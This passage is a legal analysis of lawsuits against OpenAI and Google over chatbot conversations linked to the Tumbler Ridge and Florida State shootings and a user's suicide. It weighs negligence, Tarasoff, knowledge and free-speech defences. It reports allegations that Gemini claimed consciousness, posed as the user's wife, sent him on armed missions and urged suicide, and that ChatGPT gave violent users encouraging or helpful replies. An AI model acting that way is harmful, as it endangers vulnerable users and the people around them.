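Suppose the gun shop in the opening scene is in Missouri, where negligent entrustment covers sales. The customer has passed his background check and says that his neighbour will be sorry. The dealer takes the remark for a joke and sells him a pistol at the usual price. That night the man shoots his neighbour.

If the neighbour's family sue for aiding and abetting, they will probably lose, because the dealer was careless but did not take part in the crime. His help was substantial, since the killer used the pistol. But he did not believe there would be a killing, did not want one, and treated the man like any other customer.

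They have a good case if they sue for negligent entrustment. They don't have to show that the dealer wanted the neighbour dead, or even that he believed the threat. The federal Act allows the claim because the dealer reasonably should have known of the danger. He heard the customer threaten someone while choosing a pistol, and a sensible person would have inferred that the customer might be dangerous. The customer then used the pistol as he had threatened to.

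Other versions of the sale come out differently:

| What the dealer knew and did | Negligent entrustment | Aiding and abetting |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the threat, took it for a joke and sold the pistol | Probably liable | Probably not liable |
| Heard no threat, but knew that criminals had used guns from his shop before | Not liable | Not liable |
| Believed the threat and picked out a pistol to suit the plan | Liable | Liable |

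A dealer who believes the threat but sells the pistol at the usual price, without comment, is harder to classify. He knows about a particular planned killing and supplies the weapon for it, which is close to Thomas's example of dangerous wares. But he may not care whether the killing happens. Kagan held that indifference was not enough, though she was discussing companies several sales away from the crime. The neighbour's family could avoid that argument by suing for negligent entrustment, which does not require proof of what the dealer wanted.

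## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a British Columbia user's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people. Survivors, bereaved families and the province are now suing OpenAI in San Francisco. They say the company owed a duty to people it had never dealt with, much like the dealer whose customer threatens his neighbour.

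### The shooting

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to her former secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

News reports give different death tolls because they count different people. Six victims died at the school and two at home, for a total of eight. The B.C. government (2026) uses that figure and reports 27 wounded. Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) gives a toll of nine, which includes the shooter.

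### What OpenAI knew

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained to Canada's AI minister how the company had handled the user's account, in O’Leary (2026), *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*. According to the letter, after the automated system detected the account, a person reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral to police.

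*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo from McGill University to Canadian ministers, describes several flags in June 2025 and a debate among OpenAI employees over whether to refer the case to the police.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI told NPR it did not know about this account until after the shooting (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

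In its February letter, OpenAI said that under its newer referral rules it would report the June 2025 account to police if it found it today, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

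Neither statement is an admission of a legal duty. Federal courts also don't let plaintiffs prove negligence with precautions a defendant adopted after the harm, because that might discourage companies from adopting them. Florida's appeals court took a similar view of K-Mart's own policy against selling guns to drunk customers.

The plaintiffs allege that during the June 2025 review, OpenAI's investigators decided that the account posed "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In complaints filed in September, plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint alleges Lehane's role "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes the claim but cannot yet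 prove it at first hand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. In the passages Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators had recommended a referral. No court has ruled on the dispute.

The answer would affect what the plaintiffs have to prove. If the investigators thought the threat credible and an executive overruled them, OpenAI had something close to actual knowledge of the danger, as Walmart allegedly did when its pharmacists filed forms about bad prescribers. If the investigators saw no credible threat, the plaintiffs must argue that a competent reviewer would have seen one. But even proof that executives were protecting the company's image would not establish a legal duty to call the police.

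### Who is suing

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter gravely injured, filed the first suit in March 2026 in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* reports that she alleged that OpenAI "had specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning" and that ChatGPT's design created a risk that users would become psychologically dependent on it.

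In late April seven families, including Maya's, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. The victims they represent include five people killed and two injured, according to Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. The families accuse the company of negligently failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. They also allege that the GPT-4o model played a crucial role, according to Michigan Public (2026). The aiding-and-abetting claim looks weak if the court applies the standard from Twitter's case, which requires conscious participation in the crime.

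Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

The province filed its own lawsuit on September 21. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) describes a claim for the cost of a replacement school, mental health care and other effects of the attack. The province also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

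The province's claim for money resembles Chicago's attempt to make gun companies pay for policing. American courts are often reluctant to let governments recover the cost of public services from a wrongdoer. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, Lee calls the province's legal theory new and the obstacles real. The injured and bereaved plaintiffs do not have this problem because negligence law ordinarily covers losses like theirs, so their claims depend mainly on duty and causation.

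### Whether the cases belong in Canada

In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss. Its first defence was that any case should proceed in British Columbia, not the United States (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI relies on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets an American judge dismiss a case when a court in another country could hear it and is clearly more convenient.

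OpenAI has a reasonable argument. The victims, most of the witnesses and the police investigation are in British Columbia, and Maya Gebala's mother had already sued there. The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local plaintiff's. But the plaintiffs are complaining about decisions made inside a company headquartered in California, and the documents and employees that could explain those decisions are probably there.

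This may greatly affect how much OpenAI could have to pay, because Canada's highest court caps damages for pain and suffering, while American juries often award far more. It is less clear that Canadian law would favor OpenAI on whether it had a duty to act. In *Childs*, the case about the New Year's party, the Canadian judges said that businesses that take on responsibilities to the public may have such a duty.

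### The ruling on the chat logs

OpenAI also tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT secret. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them in their entirety. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) lists OpenAI's three grounds for secrecy: the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law, and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts companies from disclosing users' messages.

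Corley accepted none of them. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. She found the reference to Canadian privacy law too vague and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The last finding could matter in other cases, because an AI provider that says it stayed silent because the law forbade it to share a user's messages will need a better argument than OpenAI made here.

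Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Corley told the plaintiffs to file most of their complaints and briefs publicly on December 8, including passages they quote from the logs. She allowed redactions of weapon-making instructions and references to third parties. The headline about releasing the conversations slightly overstates the result, because the complete logs stay under seal while the two sides negotiate and OpenAI prepares a narrower request.

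In the order, Corley made no finding about whether OpenAI was careless. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", but she wrote that it had "allegedly" answered requests for violent sexualised fantasies.

### OpenAI's reply on duty

TechCrunch reported on December 7 that OpenAI had filed another motion to dismiss, arguing that it had no duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny, the company told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny found no hearing date and no reply from the plaintiffs.

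California's general rule supports this argument. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state's highest court confirmed that a defendant who did not create a danger generally has no duty to protect others from it without a special relationship or some similar ground. The plaintiffs can therefore argue either that OpenAI had a special relationship with its user or that ChatGPT's replies helped create the danger.

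OpenAI responds to the second approach by saying that ChatGPT turned down Van Rootselaar's requests over 1,800 times and, on over 500 occasions, suggested that she get professional help. The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively, and disputes that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI says she complained about the newer versions and said she would use another company's AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent.

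The 1,800 refusals are good evidence that OpenAI's system often refused her, but they don't show how ChatGPT responded to the prompts it answered. A bar that turned a customer away on a hundred nights could still be liable for the night it served him. Without knowing how many dangerous requests she made, nobody can say whether ChatGPT refused nearly all of them or only some. Two Mother Jones articles, one relying on unnamed sources, report that ChatGPT gave her some encouraging replies.

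The same figures could also help the plaintiffs. A user whom the system has refused 1,800 times is unusual, and a jury might think someone at OpenAI should have noticed. The company would answer that a program issued the refusals and no employee saw most of them. It could add that no regulation like the one in *Masters* makes an automated refusal count against the company.

### *Tarasoff* and the therapist's duty

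The reference to a psychotherapist in OpenAI's motion comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. Rabin also had *Tarasoff* in mind when he contrasted a therapist, who must act on a threat, with a bartender, who does not have to.

Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Hospital staff decided he needed to be confined and told the campus police, orally and in writing. The officers found him rational, made him promise to stay away from her and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her, and her parents sued the therapists and the police.

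The court treated the relationship between therapist and patient as an exception to the no-duty rule. Once a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, this may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

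The parents' claim against the campus police failed. The officers also knew about the threat and had even detained Poddar, but they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff. The therapists had a duty because they had both a relationship with Poddar and knowledge of the threat. OpenAI is in effect arguing that it is in the same position as the campus police.

The plaintiffs can point out that ChatGPT had long conversations with a user who talked about her mental health and said she was a minor, which is closer to a therapist's work than a police officer's. But a therapist is trained, agrees to treat a particular person and can ask to see that person again. OpenAI's reviewer read the user's messages but had never spoken to her.

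Another difficulty is that Tarasoff was a named target. In 1980 the same court ruled against parents whose son was killed by a young offender who, before his release, had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood. The court held that the county had no duty to warn about such a general threat. Under that decision, a threat against an unnamed school would probably not create a duty to warn, though a threat against a named one might. The limit makes more sense for warnings to victims than for calls to the police, who only need to know who made the threat and where to find her.

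Legislators later clarified and narrowed the therapist's duty. California's 1985 statute applies only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, so a therapist who merely should have seen the danger is no longer liable. The statute also provides a safe harbour, under which a therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to do so, and four that have not recognised the duty in any form.

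### Lior's proposal for AI companies

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argued in April 2026 that courts should extend a limited version of this duty to AI companies. She reads *Tarasoff* as applying to people who have special knowledge of a danger posed by someone for whom they bear a particular responsibility, and she thinks that idea can extend to new relationships. She would limit the duty to conversations that automated systems flag as dangerous. She considers OpenAI's case relatively straightforward because its system flagged the conversations and people then read them.

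Lior sees a practical advantage in this approach because a court could ask the familiar question of whether a company acted reasonably once it had enough warning, without having to decide whether a chatbot is a product or what makes one defective. She would also apply the approach to users in danger of harming themselves, citing *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit over a user's suicide, as an example.

She also argues that the duty would be easier to justify for software companies than for therapists. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a patient's confidence, which both ethical codes and the law protect, while an AI company has much weaker obligations to keep its users' secrets. She doesn't discuss how the reason for those weaker obligations could also count against a duty to warn. Therapists have strict confidentiality rules and a duty to outsiders because their relationship with patients is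 close. If an AI company owes its users little confidentiality because their relationship isn't close, a court may conclude that it also isn't close enough to support a duty to warn.

Lior acknowledges that no one predicts violence well. Trained psychotherapists struggle to do it, and the people who review flagged conversations usually have less training and no chance to interview the user. Many people write about violence without intending any, so a company that reported every alarming conversation would mostly report harmless people. A police visit is a serious imposition on someone whose short story was misread.

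She is concerned about privacy because an AI company holds the conversations of millions of people, including their questions about illness, marriage and the law, whereas a therapist has a limited number of patients. A broad duty could push companies to monitor everyone and pass what they find to governments, which might in some cases violate the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. She therefore wants employees to see only what is flagged by classifiers, the programs that sort conversations by risk.

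That makes the flag very important and raises Lior's third worry. If a company owes a duty only when it knows about a danger, it can avoid the duty by not looking. She expects courts to reject such wilful blindness now that the harm is well known.

She may be too optimistic. A company that has never run a classifier has no suspicions about any particular user, so it is probably not wilfully blind in the legal sense. It knows only that some of its users must be dangerous, which is about as much as Smith & Wesson knew about its dealers. If the duty begins only when a user is flagged, OpenAI could be liable for reading Van Rootselaar's messages and misjudging them, while a rival that read nothing would not be liable. Lawmakers could remove that advantage by requiring companies to run a reasonable detection system, as federal regulations require of drug distributors, but this would increase the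 surveillance that Lior wants to limit.

### Refusing, excluding and warning

Lior's proposal mostly concerns warnings, but the lawsuits also concern what ChatGPT wrote and how Van Rootselaar returned after the ban. A court could impose a duty in any one of these areas without the others:

| Possible duty | What the AI provider must do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Not give a reply that would help the user do harm | ChatGPT refused many prompts; the plaintiffs say that other replies helped her |
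| Exclude the person | Close the account and take reasonable steps to keep her from returning | OpenAI closed one account, and she opened another |
| Warn others | Tell the police or the likely victims | OpenAI did not contact the police before the shooting |

The law on bars gives real support only to a duty to refuse the request. A bar that is liable is liable for serving a drink it should have refused. A chatbot's reply is also something the company supplies, so a plaintiff who sues over a harmful reply is suing over an act rather than a failure to act, and may not need to show a special relationship. The evidence is also better than in most bar cases. Nobody could reliably say how Nasar Khan had looked at the restaurant in Dallas, but the logs should record what Van Rootselaar typed and what ChatGPT answered.

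The comparison is weaker on causation. Alcohol makes almost anyone a worse driver, but a conversation affects different people differently, so the plaintiffs must show that particular replies made Van Rootselaar more dangerous or more capable. OpenAI can also argue that she would have got the same help elsewhere, and her remark about switching to another AI model supports this. Geistfeld saw the same difficulty in suits against gun dealers.

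Comparing OpenAI to a bar is awkward in California, because the legislature overturned *Vesely* and made bars largely immune from suits over harm done by drunk customers. The plaintiffs could reply, as Justice Anstead did to K-Mart, that a statute limiting suits against alcohol sellers protects only alcohol sellers.

Dram shop laws offer less support for a duty to exclude someone. A bartender must refuse a drunk customer but can serve him once he is sober. Florida comes closest to requiring a permanent ban, because a bar there can be liable for knowingly serving an alcoholic even when he seems sober. Negligent entrustment is a better model because the danger lies in the person rather than in a temporary condition. After Janet Delana's phone call, the Missouri shop had reason never to sell her daughter a gun.

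A gun dealer can recognise a face, but someone banned from ChatGPT can come back under another name. A strict duty to keep banned users out would require OpenAI to check every user's identity, a heavy burden on millions of harmless people. A duty of reasonable care would require less, perhaps only that OpenAI compare new accounts with the information it already held about users it had banned for violence. CVS faced a similar complaint for allegedly failing to tell one branch that another had turned a patient away.

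The law on bars gives almost no support for a duty to warn. After the server in Gaithersburg finally refused Michael Eaton another drink, even Judge Adkins, in dissent, would have required nothing more of the bar. The server did not have to call the police as he walked to his car, although she had far better reason to expect harm that night than OpenAI had in June 2025.

A bar's duty might still help the plaintiffs indirectly. Under section 39 of the Restatement (Third), a person whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if that conduct was not careless. If ChatGPT's replies before the ban made Van Rootselaar more dangerous, OpenAI arguably had to do more than close her account, and calling the police might have been the obvious step. This argument does not depend on *Tarasoff*, but the plaintiffs would have to prove that the replies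 had that effect. If ChatGPT only refused her and told her to seek help, OpenAI created no risk and the argument fails.

The plaintiffs would also have to prove that a warning would have led the RCMP to take action in the summer of 2025 that prevented the shooting the following February. In *Tarasoff*, the campus police released Poddar after a conversation, even though professionals had given them a specific warning about a named victim.

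## The Florida State University and Gavalas lawsuits

The Florida lawsuits concern a shooting at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025. In California, a father is suing Google over the death of his son, who killed himself after about two months of conversations with its chatbot, Gemini. Plaintiffs in both states describe warning signs that, as far as anyone has shown, only software processed. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, people at OpenAI had read some of the shooter's conversations before the company decided not to call the police.

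The courts may have to decide whether a company can know something that none of its employees has read. They may also have to consider two defences that bars and gun shops rarely have: that a chatbot's words are free speech, and that a federal statute protects websites from liability for what other people write.

### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University's student union in Tallahassee and wounded five other people. Police arrested a student, Phoenix Ikner. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. PBS reported at the time that Ikner had pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder.

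In her *Complaint*, Joshi (2026) relies on chat logs that Florida police obtained. She alleges that over several months and hundreds of chats, Ikner told ChatGPT he was lonely and depressed and that others had bullied him. He discussed extremist politics, suicide and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT allegedly answered his questions about guns, the attention that shootings attract and the campus. On the day of the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU, and ChatGPT described the likely public reaction.

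According to Joshi, the software did not flag that conversation or pass it to a person for review. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment (News4JAX, 2026). Deborah Kitchen also sued K-Mart for negligent entrustment, and Florida's highest court described the seller's duty in her case as covering what the seller "knows or should know". But negligent entrustment usually involves a physical object such as a rifle, so Joshi will have to persuade the judge that it can also cover access to a chatbot.

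OpenAI replied that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The point about knowledge is somewhat persuasive, because a student or a crime novelist might ask most of these questions individually. But Joshi's case depends on all of them together. In *Sanchez*, the Las Vegas pharmacy case, the danger was apparent only from the combined records of thirteen pharmacies, whereas OpenAI held all of these conversations itself. Joshi adds that a few days before the shooting, ChatGPT mentioned that Ikner had recently become a Christian, so it could carry at least some facts from one chat to another.

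Anyone who reads Ikner's logs now knows what he is accused of, which makes every question look like preparation. A fairer test would be whether trained reviewers could pick out his logs from those of many other users who asked about guns and school shootings.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after seeing the logs. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Prosecutors cannot charge ChatGPT itself, so they would normally have to prove what someone at the company knew or intended, which is harder than showing what the software wrote.

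On June 1, Florida also became the first state to bring a civil suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly dangerous design, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). Uthmeier accuses the company and Altman of putting profits ahead of Floridians' safety. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Florida is relying on consumer protection law, which mostly concerns how a company treats and informs the public, so it may not have to prove that OpenAI owed a duty to the people in the student union.

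The private suits are still in federal court. A wounded student, Reese Gourley, filed one in August and is seeking punitive damages (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing mainly that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on these motions.

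### Thirty-eight flags

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, first used Gemini for ordinary things such as help with his writing. His father, Joel, sued Google in federal court in San Jose on March 4, 2026. The suit alleges a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026).

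According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the father alleges that Gemini claimed to be conscious, called itself his son's wife and sent the son on armed "missions", one of which was meant to cause mass casualties. It then allegedly encouraged the son to kill himself. The son, who was the user, died by suicide on October 2, 2025, but the alleged missions could have killed other people too.

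The father also alleges that Google's systems placed 38 "sensitive query" flags on the account over two months, for self-harm and violence, and that nobody intervened.

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". The flags may have triggered some of those referrals. If so, the safeguard worked as Google designed it, but Google's system detected trouble dozens of times and had no stronger response. Similarly, a bartender who tells a drunk customer to get home safely and then pours him another drink has noticed the problem but has not refused service.

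Google had not answered the complaint by April 2026, and the judge had scheduled a first conference for June 2. There is no reported ruling.

The main obstacle in the suits over shootings is the rule that nobody has to control a third person. The father does not face it, because Google dealt with his son directly, much as a pharmacy deals with its customer. Nevada's highest court recognised a pharmacy's duty to its customers soon after refusing to recognise a duty to strangers. The father's difficulty is causation, because courts have often treated suicide as a person's own independent act, which breaks the causal chain. But if he proves that Gemini urged his son towards suicide, it would be hard to call the act independent.

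### What counts as a company's knowledge

Suppose that the factual allegations in both complaints are true and that no employee read the conversations. Whether each company knew of the danger still depends on what a court counts as knowledge:

| What counts | Florida State University | Gavalas |
|---|---|---|
| The model processed the words | OpenAI knew | Google knew |
| An automated system flagged the danger | OpenAI did not know | Google knew |
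| An employee read the conversations | OpenAI did not know | Google did not know |
| Reasonable monitoring would have found the danger | Open to argument | Probably, since Google's own system raised flags |

On the broadest view, OpenAI knew what Ikner typed because its model processed every word to write its replies. The law already treats employers as knowing much of what their employees know. But that rule was made for people, and the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency takes the position that a computer program cannot be anyone's agent.

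Singapore's highest court considered a related question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A firm's trading software had sold cryptocurrency for about 250 times the market price, and the court had to decide whether the firm knew that the buyers were making a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer had known or believed, because software has no knowledge of its own. That test would favor AI providers, because the engineers who train a model don't know who its individual users will be. But the majority was discussing software that always gives the same output for the same input, which chatbots generally don't.

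If processing a message counted as knowing its contents, an AI provider would know everything its users typed, and actual knowledge, usually one of the hardest states of mind to prove, would become the easiest. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, even if he did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, which would keep lawful books from readers too. An AI provider treated as knowing the contents of every message would have the same reason to refuse any request that seemed doubtful.

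The model's processing matters more to a claim about design, because strict product liability does not depend on what the seller knew about a particular customer. If ChatGPT could use Ikner's earlier messages to offer him support, a jury might ask why OpenAI had not designed it to refuse him based on those same messages.

A flag is a narrower basis for knowledge than processing, because the company built the system to pick out certain conversations and it picked out this one. Judge Pillard treated a computer's hold on a drug order in much the same way in *Masters*, but in that case a regulation defined suspicious orders. A "sensitive query" flag might mean that a man is about to kill himself or only that he typed the word "suicide", and a novelist writing a thriller could trigger 38 of them.

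Flags are therefore better evidence that a company had reason to review an account than that it knew what the review would find. A review may also cost little compared with the harm it could prevent. Suppose a trained employee spends an hour reading a repeatedly flagged account, at a cost of $50, and a death is valued as a $5 million loss. Under Learned Hand's formula, the reviews are worth their cost if they prevent at least one death per 100,000 accounts reviewed. The true burden is higher, because most of those users are harmless and would hate to have a stranger read their conversations. Even so, only a very high value on privacy would justify ignoring 38 flags for self-harm and violence on one account.

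A rule that treats a company as knowing only what a human has reviewed avoids these difficulties and fits the ordinary meaning of knowledge. It also suits the law on aiding and abetting, which requires that somebody consciously took part in a wrong. As a test for negligence, it has the same weakness as Lior's proposal, since a company could avoid liability by not reviewing anything.

The remaining possibility is to judge a company by what reasonable monitoring would have found, a standard called constructive knowledge. Hand reasoned similarly in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

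A newer suit against Google offers some evidence of what monitoring can do. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) describes a 13-year-old in North Carolina who allegedly planned her suicide with Gemini's help on a school laptop. The school's monitoring software detected a document she had titled "Funeral" and sent a crisis alert, which allowed staff to intervene. Her parents allege that Google's products sent no alert.

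The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google. The school knew who the girl was and had staff and parents it could contact. A false alert might have led only to an awkward talk with a counsellor. With an adult user, an AI provider may have nobody to contact except the police. But the example weakens any argument that software cannot detect this kind of danger, and a company could respond to an alert by restricting the account without contacting anyone.

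Reasonable monitoring is the best of the four tests for a negligence case, because a company doesn't benefit from refusing to look and the court doesn't have to pretend that software has a mind. The version of constructive knowledge a court used would still matter, because only "should know" might require a company to examine data it already holds. Florida's wording in the K-Mart case therefore favours Joshi.

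She must also show that OpenAI owed a duty. The Florida Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a defendant whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk generally owes a duty to reduce it. This gives her a better starting point than Maryland's law, under which the Warr family lost. OpenAI can answer that Ikner created the risk and that ChatGPT only gave him facts, which leads to its argument about speech.

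### Books about mushrooms and murder

Unlike a bar, ChatGPT supplies words, and the First Amendment limits lawsuits over words as well as prosecutions. After Uthmeier announced his investigation, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" using widely available information and had not encouraged illegal activity (WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). Two appeals court decisions from the 1990s, both about books, suggest how far such a defence might go.

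In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both needed liver transplants, and they sued the book's American publisher. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against them, reasoning that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to check whether its authors are right. Otherwise, publishers might stop printing useful books for fear of being held liable for mistakes.

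The judges distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They reasoned that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass. They added that software might count as a product if it failed to work as designed. A chatbot is hard to classify this way because it is software that produces prose.

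*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned a manual for contract killers. A man hired to kill a woman and her disabled son in Maryland followed many of the book's instructions and murdered them and the boy's nurse. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting the murders. The trial judge ruled for Paladin under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which protects advocacy of crime unless it is intended and likely to incite imminent lawless action.

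Judge Luttig, writing for the federal appeals court in Richmond, reversed him. Luttig reasoned that detailed instructions for committing a crime are not abstract advocacy, and that someone who deliberately helps a criminal gets no special protection just because the help consists of words. The publisher had made the unusual concession, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended criminals to use the book and had assisted this killer. Luttig thought the First Amendment might well bar liability in cases where a publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone might misuse its information. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial.

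Neither case fits ChatGPT well. OpenAI forbids users to plan violence, so a plaintiff is unlikely to prove the kind of intent that Paladin conceded. Joshi's negligence claim will therefore be hard to win if a court treats ChatGPT's replies like a published book. But ChatGPT composed its answers for one person whose other questions it had already processed, while Putnam did not write the encyclopedia and could not see who was reading it or why. A bookseller who finds the right page of a chemistry textbook for a customer who has just spoken of bombing his school is in a different position from one who recommends the book to a stranger.

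OpenAI argues that ChatGPT gave Ikner true facts, and courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable for publishing true facts. Google would find it harder to use this argument in *Gavalas*, because the father alleges that its chatbot invented missions and falsely claimed to be conscious.

### What Garcia decided

The leading decision on whether a chatbot's output is speech comes from another Florida case. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots that imitate fictional characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as its founders and Google. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that on May 21, 2025, the court let most of her claims continue, including wrongful death, but dismissed her claim for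 intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because courts had protected video games and films that allegedly led to deaths. Judge Anne Conway found that the company had not adequately explained why its app's output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that it was. She did not rule that chatbots have no First Amendment protection, and the company could have tried again with more evidence. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

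On product liability, Conway divided Garcia's claims much as *Winter* had divided the book from its contents. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, including the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in the chats. That distinction is hard to apply to Joshi's case. The lack of a system for passing dangerous conversations to a person is part of the design. An answer about a gun looks more like content, though Joshi can argue that a better-designed ChatGPT would not have given it.

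Joshi argues that ChatGPT is a product because OpenAI calls it one on its website, the public can download identical copies, and OpenAI sells it on a mass market. OpenAI's use of the word proves little, since banks call mortgages products too. The other two points are more useful, because product liability law developed for goods that a manufacturer sells to many people who can't inspect the design.

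Conway's decision does not bind the judge in Joshi's FSU lawsuit, who sits in a different federal district. No appeals court will review the decision, because the parties in Conway's case agreed in January 2026 to settle. Joshi has argued that the First Amendment cannot protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), so the judge in her case may have to decide what Conway left open.

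Delaware judge Meghan Adams has since allowed another suit over a chatbot's statements to continue. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes her July 24 ruling on Robby Starbuck's claim that Bard, Gemini's predecessor, falsely accused him of sexual assault. Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents and put off the newer questions. The decision is of limited help to Joshi, because defamation law concerns false statements and OpenAI says ChatGPT's statements were true.

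To show knowledge, Starbuck also alleged that Google had deliberately biased its model against him, citing the chatbot's own statements. Adams declined to reject this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence, because it was not yet clear whether the software could understand its own programming. Plaintiffs have reason to be wary of this kind of evidence, since Starbuck's main complaint is that the same chatbot makes things up.

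### Section 230 and generated text

The other defence comes from section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) describes the statute as shielding companies from liability over the comments, ads, pictures and videos on their platforms. If someone posts a libel on a social network, the victim can usually sue the person who posted it but not the network.

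Section 230 protects a company if it provides an online service and the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. In a suit over cryptocurrency scams, for example, a federal judge in California held that section 230 protected Google from claims about fraudulent Play Store apps that other people had made (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*).

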